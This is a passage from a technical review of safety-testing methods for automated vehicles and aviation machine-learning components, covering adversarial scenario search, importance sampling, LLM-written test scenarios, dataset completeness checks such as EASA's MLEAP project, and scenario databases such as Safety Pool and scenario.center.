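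Despite the probability model, the search found some far-fetched cases in which an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated towards another just as they were about to pass, too late for any advice to help. Real pilots receive an earlier traffic alert that makes such a blunder less likely, but the simulator did not model its effect. Filtering out unrealistic failures therefore depends on modelling the pilots accurately.

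Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side with the same seeds, rewarding the algorithm when one system failed and the other did not. This is a practical way to filter out unavoidable failures, because the other system's success shows that the aircraft could have stayed apart. For each of 2,700 encounters, they kept the ten best sequences. ACAS X alone failed in 28 sequences, and when they reversed the search, TCAS alone failed in 39. But the 28 came from only 10 starting encounters and the 39 from 22, so many were variants of one another. TCAS therefore had 39% more failures than ACAS X when counted by sequence, but more than twice as many when counted by encounter. RTCA, the US body that sets aviation standards, accepted ACAS X as the next standard in September 2018.

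### Importance sampling and dense reinforcement learning

Importance sampling also makes dangerous events more frequent, but it weights each crash to correct for the increase. Let P(x) be the probability of a run x in natural traffic and q(x) its probability in the altered simulator. A crash in run x counts with the weight P(x) / q(x). If one driver in 10,000 cuts in dangerously and the simulator raises this to one in ten, a crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash. The weighted average over all runs estimates the natural crash rate, and the runs that end in a crash form a collection of failures.

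Choosing q is difficult when a run involves many vehicles over many seconds, so Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to do it. In a preliminary experiment, the network controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the automated car and received a reward of 20 for each crash. It did not improve with ordinary reinforcement learning, because almost every step in its training data was uneventful. Their dense reinforcement learning estimates the risk at each step of a crash within about a second, deliberately erring on the high side. It drops the steps where this estimate is zero and joins up the rest. This removed 99.3% of the steps and 80.5% of the runs, and the network then learned to cause crashes.

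In the main experiment, the other vehicles drove naturally most of the time, and the network chose when one of them should make a hostile move and which move to make. The crash rate rose about 20,000-fold, to 3.2 per thousand tests. To estimate the natural crash rate to within about 30%, the team needed 91,000 tests on average instead of 190 million, a 2,100-fold reduction. This reduction is smaller than the rise in crashes because crashes carry unequal weights, and a few heavily weighted ones can dominate the estimate. At a simulated German roundabout, the team needed 3,760 tests instead of 8.9 million. Across all its experiments, the team reports speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times.

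When the team let the network learn from runs it was steering, crashes became more frequent during training, but the estimate of the natural crash rate was too low. They solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed policy. The weights also depend entirely on P, the model of natural driving. They correct for how often the search samples unlikely manoeuvres, but if P gives a manoeuvre zero probability, any crash it causes adds nothing to the estimate.

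### Mapping the boundary between passing and failing

An engineer cannot tell from a list of failures how close the system is to failing elsewhere. In the simple cut-in model, with a closing speed of 30 km/h, the car crashes if the gap is below 8.5 metres. Testers using a grid with 5-metre steps see a crash at 5 metres and none at 10, so they know only that the boundary lies between the two. Halving the step for all four parameters would take about 16 times as many runs.

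Régnier and colleagues' method concentrates on this boundary. It first runs random scenarios and optimises towards a failure far from the scenarios already tried. It repeats this to map the failures without collecting near-copies. A scenario lies on the boundary if it has both passing and failing neighbours, where a neighbour differs by at most one step in each parameter. In their example, almost a third of all scenarios were on the boundary, because a scenario with many parameters has many neighbours (up to 80 with four parameters).

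Simulating every border case would take a lot of computing time, so the method predicts their results. A neural network trained for this was not robust enough, so the method instead uses mixed-integer linear programming, an optimisation technique, to find equations for flat or curved surfaces through the parameter space. Each surface cuts off a region that contains only passing scenarios, and any scenario left after the last cut is treated as failing. If the failures form several separate groups, the method handles each group on its own. Computing the equations takes a long time, but applying them to a new scenario is almost immediate.

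It makes sense to run expensive track tests at the border between passing and failing, where small differences in the vehicle's reactions decide the outcome. Far inside the failing region, many crashes are unavoidable. However, the equations are based on a sample, so a region they mark as passing could still contain an isolated failure between the sampled points.

### Formal conformance testing

None of these searches can show that it has missed nothing. Exhaustive methods can, but only for a model small enough to enumerate. The PRISSMA partners built such a model to generate scenarios for a simulator, and Régnier and colleagues describe the steps:

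1. The street becomes a grid on which a car and several obstacles move from cell to cell.
2. Software works out every state that the model can reach. For a 10 × 10 grid with one car and two moving obstacles, a laptop needed less than a minute to generate 27,168 states and 50,719 transitions between them.
3. The tester states a test purpose, such as a collision between two particular road users.
4. Software extracts a graph of all the sequences of moves that lead to it, and then a set of tests that together use every transition in that graph.
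5. A translator converts the tests into scenarios for CARLA, a driving simulator.

They tried this on ten configurations of a T-junction, a motorway and a crossroads, and generated collisions, near misses and safe arrivals. In later work, they ran a perception component through such scenarios and checked its estimates of collision risk against formal requirements.

The method guarantees that, in the model, every scenario leads to the chosen situation and the tests cover every transition that can contribute to it. Random generation guarantees neither, and Régnier and colleagues note that its redundancy is hard to detect. These guarantees apply only to the model, which leaves out glare, rain and small differences in speed. Three road users that each fill one cell could be arranged on this grid in 970,200 ways, but the model has far fewer states because it fixes where everyone starts, gives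 the car a list of moves and lets obstacles move freely only near the car. Using every transition once also does not test every order of events.

### Scenarios written by language models and agents

All of these methods require someone to write the logical scenario or the model first. A language model can write scenarios from a sentence, a crash report or a description of the ODD, but its output may contain syntax errors or contradict itself. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) deals with this by placing a scenario language between the crash data and the final simulation script.

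*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses much stricter checks. The language model drafts a formal specification. Ordinary software then checks it, works out which road user may bring about each condition, and fixes the order in which the attacker and the automated car act. A monitor accepts or rejects the finished scenario. Separate checking programs judged 203 of the 204 accepted scenarios valid. When the researchers removed the fixed order, 41% of the cut-ins became collisions with a car that had not yet reacted. With the checks in place, learned driving planners still failed in situations where failure was avoidable. The method produced valid scenarios for 11 of the 16 types of pre-crash situation that the public driving data can express.

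Other projects use language models for more of the process. *PlannerForge* (Gao, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses agents to generate, retrieve and modify scenarios, run them and analyse the results. As Hodge and colleagues point out, the user still has to describe the critical scenario in advance, so the system automates testing more than discovery. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) pairs a "student" model with a "teacher" model in a loop that adapts to the outcome of each simulation. But it compares the pair only with the student alone, so an improvement could come from the teacher's greater ability rather than the division of roles.

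Hodge and colleagues' system runs on a laptop and uses two open language models. One writes scenarios from a description of the environment, the system under test and its safety requirements, and the other criticises them. After a revision, a simulator runs each scenario 50 times. If the system under test succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, hits obstacles more than 24 times or completes less than 75% of its task on average, the models write variations of that scenario. Otherwise they write a new one, guided by a short list of recent scenarios.

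The system under test was a simulated robot that had to visit up to 20 numbered tiles in order in a circular room while avoiding obstacles. Hodge and colleagues compared the agents with two random generators, one placing 1 to 10 movable obstacles and the other 5 to 10. Each of the three methods produced 512 scenarios, which gave 25,600 runs per method. The robot succeeded in 82.0% of the runs from the first random generator and 79.6% from the second, or about 4,600 and 5,200 failures. In the agents' scenarios, it succeeded less often and collided more.

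However, a run counts as a success if the robot reaches the last tile, even if it hits obstacles on the way. In one of the agents' worst scenarios, the robot finished 43 of 50 runs but collided 144 times. The safety requirement was zero collisions, so the success rate understates the failures for all three methods.

These results also include near-copies. The scenario with the lowest score was a revised version of the one with 144 collisions, with almost the same description. The critic's feedback was to put fewer obstacles near the start, partly to reduce crashes, even though a stress test is meant to expose failures. Collisions fell to 89, but the number of runs that timed out rose from 2 to 15. Some of the failures may also have been unavoidable, since the robot cannot detect when obstacles have blocked every path. Checking for an open path before each run would filter those out.

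The comparison with random generation is also weaker than it looks. The agents usually chose the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit despite their instructions. The random generators spread their choices over the whole range, so many of their scenarios were easier from the start. Just raising the minimum from one obstacle to five lowered the robot's success rate by 2.4 percentage points. The agents may well have found harder layouts, but Hodge and colleagues would need a third random generator that always places 10 obstacles and 20 tiles to show this.

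## How are test datasets built and checked for gaps?

A driving scenario contains only a few pedestrians, drawn from a simulator's limited stock of figures, but a detector used on the road has to recognise people in every kind of clothing, posture and light. Testers therefore also run the detector on its own, on thousands of photographs that people have already labelled with the right answer. This measures how often the detector misses someone and which people it misses, while the scenarios test whether the whole vehicle copes with a miss. Testers also run runway detectors for aircraft on their own, using labelled photographs.

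Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues (2021) explain in *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts* why learned components need this kind of test. Nobody can fully specify their behaviour, so the requirement has to be probabilistic, such as recognising 91% of stop signs. Each labelled photograph is one test case, and a single short program can run them all. Testers can also allow for chance in the selection of photographs, for example by requiring 99.9% confidence that the true accuracy is at least 95%.

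### What an average hides

Test reports on learned components usually give one overall figure without listing the failed cases. Since developers can rarely trace a failure to a defect inside a learned model, they revise it only if the overall figure misses the target, according to Jöckel and colleagues. These invented results for a pedestrian detector show what they can overlook:

| Group | Images | Detected | Accuracy |
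|---|---|---|---|
| People on foot | 9,800 | 9,680 | 98.8% |
| Wheelchair users | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,800 | 98% |

The detector misses four in ten of the 200 wheelchair users but still comfortably meets a 95% target for overall detection. It would meet the target even if it missed all of them, because the overall detection rate would fall only to 96.8%.

A draft international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), would require a separate judgement for each part of the domain. Developers would set the thresholds before the final tests and justify them in writing. With a threshold of 95% for each group, this detector would fail. But the rule helps only if someone has labelled wheelchair users as a group.

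An average can also hide how serious an error is. *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a report for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, gives the example of a speech system that transcribes "Now investments will be made in Asia" as "No investments will be made in Asia". The system gets six of the seven words right but reverses the meaning.

### Building the test set

Testers start by specifying the domain, which takes more detail for a runway detector than for the aircraft. "Daylight approaches in light rain" may be enough for the aircraft, but the detector's specification also needs ranges for the distance and angle to the runway, the height of the sun, the state of the surface and the dirt on the lens. Testers should also record which values go together, since snow on the runway is unlikely at 30 °C.

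They then decide how many images each condition needs. According to Jöckel and colleagues, the usual practice is to take a representative sample without setting any such requirements, which can leave out conditions such as snow-covered traffic signs. Quotas prevent this, but they distort the average. Suppose the pedestrian test set had 1,000 images of wheelchair users and 1,000 of people on foot. At the same detection rates, the raw accuracy would be only 79%. If wheelchair users make up 2% of pedestrians in real traffic, the testers can correct for this by weighting each group:

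0.98 × 98.8% + 0.02 × 60% = 98.0%

If testers include extra images of a rare group, they can measure accuracy reliably for that group, and also for ordinary traffic if they know each group's real share. With only ten images of wheelchair users, one more miss would lower the measured accuracy for that group by ten percentage points.

Consecutive video frames from one landing are almost identical, so if testers divide the frames at random between training and testing, the test set will contain near-copies of training images and the detector will look better than it is. It is safer to put all the frames from a flight in the same set, and safer still to reserve entire airports for testing. Under ISO/IEC's draft, the content of test data should be independent of the training data, as far as practical.

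People do most of the labelling by hand, and the right answer is not always clear. For example, one person may mark the start of a runway at the edge of the paved surface, while another marks it at the line where aircraft may touch down. The testers need a written rule for such cases before labelling starts. A second person can then label a sample without seeing the first set of labels, and any disagreements will show where the rule is unclear.

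Software can help by flagging images on which a confident model disagrees with the label. EASA's contractors tried one such tool, Cleanlab, on photographs of damaged aircraft. It flagged three labels, but in each case the human label was better and the model had missed some damage. This was a poor trial of the tool, because most of the images came from the model's own training data. Cleanlab was more useful for finding simple flaws in the dataset. Among 3,659 training photographs of dents, it found 284 blurred images and 143 near-duplicates.

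Finally, a test set becomes less reliable once developers know which images the model failed on. They can build the next model around those images, so a better score no longer shows that the model has improved in general. Jöckel and colleagues therefore want a new test set after every failed attempt. They also separate analysis, which looks for weak points that developers can fix, from testing, which measures performance on representative data. This requires two collections, one for finding failures and one that nobody opens until the final measurement.

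### What the MLEAP project found

The fullest published trial of methods for checking such datasets comes from aviation. In the two-year MLEAP project for EASA, Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis examined three applications of machine learning. One transcribes radio messages from air traffic control, and another finds dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft. The third is ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system.

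EASA calls a dataset complete if it sufficiently covers the whole ODD, and representative if its key characteristics are distributed as they are in actual use. The two aims conflict. If one landing in a thousand takes place in snow, a representative set of 10,000 images has ten snowy ones, too few to test the detector in snow. The MLEAP partners consider this trade-off unavoidable and want developers to document how they made it.

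EASA also distinguishes three kinds of unusual input. An edge case has a rare value of one ODD parameter, such as the sun just above the horizon. A corner case has rare values of at least two parameters, such as a very low sun over a flooded runway. An outlier lies outside the permitted range of at least one parameter. A detector should work on edge and corner cases, but for an outlier the system mainly needs to detect that it has left its ODD.

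The partners applied six main kinds of check to the aviation data, besides Cleanlab:

| Method | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | A plot that reduces each image to two numbers | Revealed thin coverage of lightning damage |
| Search for missing combinations | Labels for speakers' sex, accent and role | Found few women with Italian, Portuguese or Chinese accents |
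| Entropy | How much information the images and labels contain | Useful as a rough check |
| Neuron coverage | Which parts of the network the images activate | Suggested that the lightning data was representative |
| Feature-space measures | Balance between classes and closeness to their boundaries | Inconclusive |
| Expert comparison | The data against the population expected in use | Limited by missing reference figures |

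The favourable result from neuron coverage deserves little weight. The lightning collection had 28 images for training, six for validation and three for testing, and three photographs cannot represent lightning damage in general. The principal component analysis plot was unfavourable, with the lightning images either unrepresentative of a narrow range or scattered thinly over a wide one.

When experts check a dataset for gaps, the result depends heavily on the reference they compare it with. Women made 25% of the radio recordings in one dataset, but hold only 4.9% of jobs as pilots, controllers and maintenance technicians worldwide, so the MLEAP partners rated the data as inadequately representative. That rating follows from the definition of representativeness, although the extra recordings of women make it easier to test whether the system understands them. For ACAS Xu, the partners arbitrarily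 classed any distance above 2,000 feet as safe, which put 95% of the data in the safe class. They acknowledged that the classes were wrong. A drone at 150 feet per second and an airliner at 1,000 feet per second, flying head-on, would close a 2,000-foot gap in less than two seconds.

The most instructive result came from testing the speech models on recordings made by others. The measure was the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken, and the target was 10% or less.

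| Model | Airbus recordings | ATCO2 recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus's own model | 11.43% | 91.05% |
| An open-source model | 34.63% | 36.27% |
| The same open-source model after further training on Airbus data | 14.76% | 29.85% |

Airbus had collected its recordings only at French airports and trained its model on English spoken with a French accent. The ATCO2 recordings contain other accents, other equipment, and airport and airline names that were new to the model. On a test set from the French airports alone, the model would have appeared to fall just short of its target. More recordings from those airports would only have made the 11% figure more precise.

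EASA's report concludes that no single method is enough and the field is still immature. None of the tools could measure completeness or representativeness directly, and most worked only for certain kinds of data. The partners recommend combining several methods, some applied before training and others that use the trained model.

### Finding the weak groups

If the images have labels such as weather and time of day, a program can calculate the network's accuracy for every combination of labels and list the worst. Without such labels, it can group the images by how the network responds to them and look for groups with many errors. A person then has to work out what the images in each of those groups have in common.

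Checking many groups produces false alarms. Suppose a program checks 1,000 groups of 50 images each, and the detector's true accuracy is 98% in all of them. By chance alone, about 18 groups will contain four or more misses, a measured accuracy of 92% or lower. Testers therefore need to retest the detector on new images from each suspicious group before they report a weakness.

Another method is to look for images unlike the training data. EASA's report describes a measure called surprise adequacy, which compares the network's internal activations for different images. One version is the ratio a / b, where a is the distance from the new image to the nearest training image of the class the network predicts, and b is the distance from that training image to the nearest one of any other class. If a = 1 and b = 4, the ratio is 0.25 and the image looks typical of its class. If a = 6 and b = 2,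 the ratio is 3 and the image is worth checking by hand. But an unfamiliar image may get a low score if the network has learned to ignore some feature, because the activations look normal.

**Image corruptions.** Testers can also add snow, fog, blur or noise to existing photographs and measure how far performance falls. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, did this for a stop-sign detector and for a network that marks railway tracks in images:

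| System and change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stop signs missed, with added snow | 3.33% | 32.6% |
| Track-marking score, with added fog | 57.68% | 43.87% |
| Track-marking score, with random noise | 57.89% | Below 5% |

The score in the last two rows is the overlap between the area the network marks and the correct area, divided by their combined area and averaged over the classes. The railway images had looked thorough because they contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, but the labels did not include fog, and the images showed only sunny, rainy and cloudy weather.

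These figures show that the networks are sensitive to snow and fog, but not how often they would fail in winter. Sahu and Carlan do not report how heavy the added snow was, or whether people could still recognise the signs. They also tried a monitor that rejects images whose activation patterns are missing from the training data. The detector missed 7.9% of stop signs in the snowy images that the monitor accepted. We cannot tell whether this is an improvement without knowing how many images the monitor rejected, because a car that rejects most images in snow can detect hardly any signs.

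ISO/IEC's draft would require developers to test disturbances separately where possible and also in meaningful combinations, because some failures, like the shuttle's collision in the rain, occur only when two conditions are present at once.

**Metamorphic tests.** In a metamorphic test, testers change the input in a way that should either leave the answer the same or change it in a known way. The snow test is an example of the first kind, because a stop sign is still a stop sign when it snows. For the second kind, testers might mirror a street photograph and check that the boxes the detector draws around pedestrians move to the mirrored positions.

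Many of these tests only compare two of the detector's outputs, so testers can use any amount of unlabelled video. But a detector can pass by making the same mistake both times, such as missing a wheelchair user in both the original and the mirrored image. Testers also need to limit how much they change an image, because with dense enough fog, "nothing visible" becomes the correct answer.

**Corner-case datasets.** Instead of altering ordinary images, testers can collect unusual ones. Ordinary collections contain few of them, as the CV-HAZOP experts found when they checked KITTI. EASA's report reproduces a scheme from automated driving that sorts corner cases into five levels:

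| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Pixel | Dirt on the windscreen, overexposure |
| Domain | Snow, or traffic signs from another continent |
| Object | A bear, or a person with a walking frame |
| Scene | A fence across the street, or a crowd of demonstrators |
| Scenario | A person suddenly walking into the road |

Scenario-level cases develop over time, so testers need labelled video or driving scenarios rather than single photographs. Testers can also use the scheme to check whether a dataset is balanced, since one with many images of bears and fallen trees may have none taken through a dirty lens.

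People can also make difficult inputs on purpose. On Dynabench, a research platform that the same report describes, users write examples to fool a model, and developers then add them to its training data. This improves the model, but those examples can no longer be used to test it, so corner-case datasets need a steady supply of new ones. An error rate on such a dataset is a poor guide to errors in ordinary use, because the collectors chose the images for their difficulty.

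### Synthetic images as a remedy

When real images are missing, developers can generate them or alter existing ones. This is much cheaper than photographing real fog, for example, and the correct label is already known. The MLEAP partners tried it on the aircraft photographs, adding 20 altered images for each original of lightning damage and five for each original of a dent. On the plot, the lightning images then filled much of the empty space. The pattern of the dent images changed considerably, however, which suggests that the new set represents real dents less well. According to EASA's report, the alterations mostly spread out the information already present in the images.

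The apparent gain for lightning damage also calls for caution, because twenty altered copies of a photograph all show the same strike on the same aircraft. They can test whether the detector still works at a different angle or brightness, but not whether it recognises kinds of damage missing from the original photographs.

Altered images can also be unrealistic. In real fog, contrast falls with distance roughly as e^(−3d/V), where d is the distance and V the visibility. With a visibility of 100 metres, a pedestrian 20 metres away keeps about 55% of their contrast, and one 60 metres away keeps about 17%. A filter that reduces contrast evenly across the picture would make the near pedestrian too faint or the distant one too clear. Jöckel and colleagues say it is unclear how far results on such data apply to real inputs. Sahu and Carlan used altered images because they lacked the resources to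 collect new ones, and they leave open whether synthetic test data is acceptable.

A failure on a synthetic image is still useful because testers can photograph the real condition to confirm it, but a pass is much weaker evidence. Synthetic images therefore belong mainly in the collection for finding failures. Before using them in the final measurement, testers should show on a smaller set of real images that the detector's performance falls by about the same amount in real fog as in artificial fog.

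### What assessors ask for

A good test set is of little use in an approval unless the developer can explain to an outsider why it is good enough. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, sets out a procedure for this. The procedure starts with a profile of the application and its intended use, and covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The first step in each dimension is to assess how much protection the application needs. The next is to set out, for each area of risk, the objectives, the criteria for meeting them, the measures taken and an overall judgement.

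The catalogue groups the measures under data, the AI component, its embedding in a larger system, and operation. For a pedestrian detector that performs poorly in low sun, the developer might list adding images with glare, retraining the network, checking the camera with radar, and recording pedestrians missed in service. Reliability in standard cases and robustness are separate areas of risk, so a high average score on ordinary images would not demonstrate both.

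EASA's report asks more specifically that developers document whether they have ensured that their data is complete and representative, which methods they used, and why they chose them. Experts should then judge whether this is sufficient. In the MLEAP trials, missing information and limited access to models restricted what the partners could check. They had no reference figures for the accents of pilots and controllers, so they could not properly judge whether the mix of accents was representative. They could not see the dent model's internal activations, which ruled out one of the checks. The model trained on the altered images was not available when they measured neuron coverage, so they could not compare it with the original. Before starting work, an assessor would do well to ask for figures on the conditions of use, access to the model's internal activations, and every version of the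 model that the developer wants to compare.

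## How is a scenario database built and run?

Unlike a labelled photograph, a recording of traffic is not a complete test, because the vehicle under test may drive differently from the recorded driver, and the other road users then have to react to it. Database operators therefore turn recordings into scenarios that a tester can search, change and run. The same database also holds scenarios that experts write from hazard analysis.

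### From a recording to a cut-in

Take an ordinary motorway cut-in, with invented figures. Car B pulls out of the right-hand lane in front of car A, which is faster.

A drone can film every vehicle on a short stretch of road, but usually only in daylight and calm weather. A roadside camera can record all year, but only in one place. A car with sensors covers many kinds of road, but other vehicles block part of its view.

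Software turns any of these recordings into tracks, which are lists of where each road user was at each moment. SYNERGIES's *Data Model & Specification*, from an EU project for sharing scenarios, requires at least ten observations a second and a map of the road. Each road user must keep the same identifier and class throughout, so a van cannot become a car halfway. Three of the observations might look like this:

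| Time | B's position relative to the lane line | B's speed | A's speed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 1.75 m outside A's lane | 24 m/s | 28 m/s | 26 m |
| 2.0 s | On the line | 24 m/s | 28 m/s | 18 m |
| 4.0 s | 1.75 m inside A's lane | 24 m/s | 25 m/s | 13 m |

A program then searches the tracks for events that match rules written by experts. A rule for cut-ins could require that B's centre crosses into A's lane, that B is then the nearest vehicle ahead of A, and that B stays in the lane for at least a second. Without the last condition, a car driving close to the line could trigger the rule repeatedly, because its measured position jumps slightly between observations. In this example, the rule finds a cut-in at 2.0 seconds, with a time to collision of 18 / 4 = 4.5 seconds.

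In *scenario.center* (2024), Schuldes, Glasmacher and Eckstein describe a database at RWTH Aachen University that does all this automatically. They ran it on inD, a set of 13,499 tracks that drones recorded at four German intersections. The software divided the drives into 7,538 segments, each from the point of view of one vehicle, and found 59,253 "base scenarios" in them. A base scenario is a relation between two road users, such as following or crossing.

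A manual check of 150 of the base scenarios found no errors. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as 2% (at 95% confidence), or about 1,200 base scenarios. The check also covered only what the software had found. To find what the software had missed, someone would have to label part of the recording without seeing its results.

Errors in the tracks can also produce false scenarios. SYNERGIES allows errors of 0.2 metres in position and size and 0.1 m/s in speed. At worst, these would put the time to collision in the example between 4.1 and 4.9 seconds, which is tolerable. The allowed heading error of 2 degrees matters more. At 24 m/s, it would make a car seem to drift sideways at 0.8 m/s, almost as fast as B changes lanes. A rule based on heading could therefore report lane changes that never happened, so using the car's position relative to the lane markings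 is safer.

### Parameters, duplicates and labels

The software next reduces the cut-in to four numbers: 101 km/h for A, 86 km/h for B, a gap of 18 metres and a lane change lasting 4 seconds. With thousands of recorded cut-ins, analysts can replace the guessed ranges of a logical scenario with measured distributions. Kitajima, Uchida and colleagues (2022) propose a method for doing this that also examines correlations between the parameters. Drivers rarely combine a very short gap with a very high closing speed, so a program that draws the two independently generates many cut-ins that hardly anyone would attempt. Schuldes and colleagues avoid this by modelling the dependencies that have a causal or mathematical reason.

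Suppose another recording contains a cut-in at 101 and 87 km/h with a gap of 17 metres. Each parameter differs from that of the earlier cut-in by at most 2% of its range in the logical scenario, so testers would learn almost nothing from running both. But if the operator simply deletes one, the database no longer shows how common such cut-ins are.

In *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) estimate risk by multiplying how often a vehicle meets each scenario by the probability of a crash and the severity of the consequences, then adding up the results over the whole operational design domain (ODD). When a database contains many similar events, it is therefore better to keep one for testing, along with a count of the events and the distance over which the vehicles recorded them, so that the frequency can be calculated.

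The labels describe the scenario in terms of the ODD, often using a standard called OpenLABEL. The cut-in might have these:

- Road type: motorway
- Manoeuvre: cut-in
- Road users: two cars
- Conditions: daylight, no rain
- Gap on entry: 18 m

A tester can then search for motorway cut-ins with a gap below 20 metres. *A Reproducible Reference Architecture for Automated Driving Scenario Databases* (2026) describes a system, built by the Spanish research centre Vicomtech, that first looks up the categories in an index and then compares the numbers. It doesn't need to open the scenario files, but it can't find anything that nobody labelled. If the labels leave out rain, a search for rain will miss the scenario even when the video shows a wet road.

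### Storage and export

Vicomtech's system stores each scenario's files, labels and parameters with an identifier, a version number and a status. A new scenario starts as a draft. Software checks that the files follow the standards and the contents are plausible, for example that no two vehicles overlap at the start. Scenarios that fail are quarantined, and searches normally return only published ones. Any change to the files creates a new version. Each exported package includes checksums, short codes that no longer match if someone alters a file, which an authority could use to confirm that it is running the same scenario as the manufacturer.

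The export consists mainly of two files. The OpenDRIVE file describes the road, including its geometry, lanes, markings and signals. The OpenSCENARIO file describes the road users, what they do and what triggers each action. For the cut-in, it could specify that B drives at 24 m/s and starts a four-second lane change when A is 26 metres behind.

The trigger is necessary because the automated car takes A's place. Suppose B repeats its recorded movements, and the automated car drives 2 m/s slower than the original driver for the ten seconds before B enters the lane. The automated car will be 20 metres further back, so the gap will be 38 metres instead of 18 and the test will be harmless. If B instead waits until the automated car is 26 metres behind, the cut-in will still be close.

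Replaying a recording can also cause crashes that don't reflect how well the system under test drives. If the automated car brakes where the original driver did not, a recorded car behind it may hit it. Schuldes and colleagues offer both plain replay and a version in which a driver model takes over when such a conflict arises. They warn that many simulators support only part of OpenSCENARIO, or interpret it differently. The same file may therefore produce different tests in two simulators.

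### Drawing the tests

Testers now choose exact values from the ranges. In this invented example, the ranges come from similar recordings:

| Parameter | Original recording | Range in similar recordings | One test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car (A) | 101 km/h | 80 to 130 km/h | 115 km/h |
| Speed of the car cutting in (B) | 86 km/h | 70 to 120 km/h | 85 km/h |
| Gap on entry | 18 m | 8 to 60 m | 14 m |
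| Duration of the lane change | 4 s | 2.5 to 7 s | 3 s |

With a time to collision of 1.7 seconds, this test is harder than the recorded event. It is still fair, because a car that reacts within 0.5 seconds can avoid contact by braking at 3.5 m/s². Testers can sample values in proportion to how often they occur in traffic, or use a search algorithm to look for failures in the same ranges.

*Definition of Procedures of Scenario Management and Results Analysis*, by Quintero, Bohn and colleagues, lists what engineers must add to these values in MOSAR, a scenario manager from the French research institute SystemX: the starting conditions, the triggers, when the simulation should stop, and what the system must do to pass. MOSAR stores a scenario as a series of key moments, so engineers must also specify how each road user gets from one to the next.

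Schuldes and colleagues tried the whole process on a cruise control system, using scenarios from the intersections. The times to collision were shorter in simulation than in the recordings, which suggests that the system drove more aggressively than the human drivers had. This was only a demonstration with a few example scenarios, but it shows one advantage of recorded scenarios, which is that the system's response can be compared with a human driver's.

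### Scenarios from accident records

Most recordings of ordinary traffic contain no crashes, so database builders also use accident records. The team behind Safety Pool, a British database, looks for patterns in accident databases and insurance claims, according to an interview with Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick in *Safety Pool Scenario Database explained* (James, 2023).

A police report usually gives the place, the light, the weather and the manoeuvres, but investigators often have to reconstruct the speeds. Suppose a car skidded for 20 metres before stopping. If it braked at 7 m/s², its initial speed was √(2 × 7 × 20) = 16.7 m/s, or 60 km/h. But the investigators may know only that the braking was between 6 and 8 m/s², which gives a range of 56 to 64 km/h. A record like this therefore produces a logical scenario with ranges. If two cars were involved, testers can replace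 either one with the automated vehicle.

Accident records are a biased sample. The police are more likely to record serious injuries than minor collisions, and they often don't hear about a cyclist who falls while avoiding a car door. Insurance claims add some minor collisions but leave out those that drivers settle privately. Suppose there are 1,000 crashes of each of two types, and the police record 90% of one type and 10% of the other. The records will contain 900 crashes of the first type and 100 of the second, and testers who choose scenarios in proportion to these records will test the first type nine times as often.

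Hospital records can help analysts estimate the missing share and adjust the weights, but weighting cannot restore a type of crash that has no records. Accident records from human driving contain few near misses and few of the dangers that human drivers handle easily but an automated vehicle might not. For example, they contain few cases of a car braking hard for a shadow. These cases have to come from recorded driving, hazard analysis or simulation.

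### The existing databases

The figure of 250,000 scenarios often quoted for Safety Pool dates from January 2023, when more than 500 organisations had registered. In the University of Warwick's *Test Scenario*, Safety Pool's managers still call it the world's largest public scenario database but give no newer figure. Japan's equivalent, SAKURA, started with motorways. Kitajima, of the Japan Automobile Research Institute, reports that the urban part of SAKURA is based on 58 functional scenarios involving vehicles and 8 involving pedestrians. Vicomtech's paper mentions CommonRoad, a research platform with more than 60,000 scenarios.

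| Database | Main sources | Published size | Access | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Pool | Accidents, insurance claims, driving data, analysis of system designs | Over 250,000 scenarios (2023) | Public section, and a restricted one for contributors | Sharing tests between companies and authorities |
| scenario.center | Traffic recordings | 59,253 base scenarios from inD (2024) | Public demonstration | Extracting scenarios automatically, including urban ones |
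| MOSAR | Driving, simulation, track tests, accidents, experts, regulators | Not stated | Restricted areas for each group of users | Describing scenarios and comparing results |
| SAKURA | Traffic recordings | 66 urban functional scenarios | Passwords for Japanese carmakers (2023 plan) | Tests of reasonably foreseeable situations |
| CommonRoad | Curated research scenarios | Over 60,000 scenarios (2026) | Online platform | Comparing motion-planning software |

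These sizes are counts of different things. Safety Pool stores functional and logical scenarios, and in the earlier example one logical cut-in scenario produced 4,800 concrete ones. A base scenario in scenario.center is one relation between two road users, so a car crossing a busy junction can generate several within seconds. Khastgir puts ease of use, relevance to the ODD and diversity first, and says the amount of content should not be the target.

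The Dutch research organisation TNO runs StreetWise, which draws on recorded driving. TNO's researchers are especially interested in how often each scenario occurs. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) addresses how much of the relevant traffic a database covers.

Schuldes and colleagues built scenario.center, and they credit it with the most features in their comparison with several rivals. They still make a useful criticism of Safety Pool, which they say cannot combine the parameters of two logical scenarios of the same type, such as two left turns, into one distribution. If so, a tester can find many left turns in Safety Pool but cannot easily tell which combinations of speed and distance are missing.

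### One search across several databases

A manufacturer whose vehicle will drive in several countries may need scenarios from several of these databases. The EU project SUNRISE, which ended in August 2025, built a way to search them together. *Ensuring AVs can safely navigate everything in their path*, published by CORDIS, the EU's research information service, describes it as an online platform with central access to a growing number of external databases.

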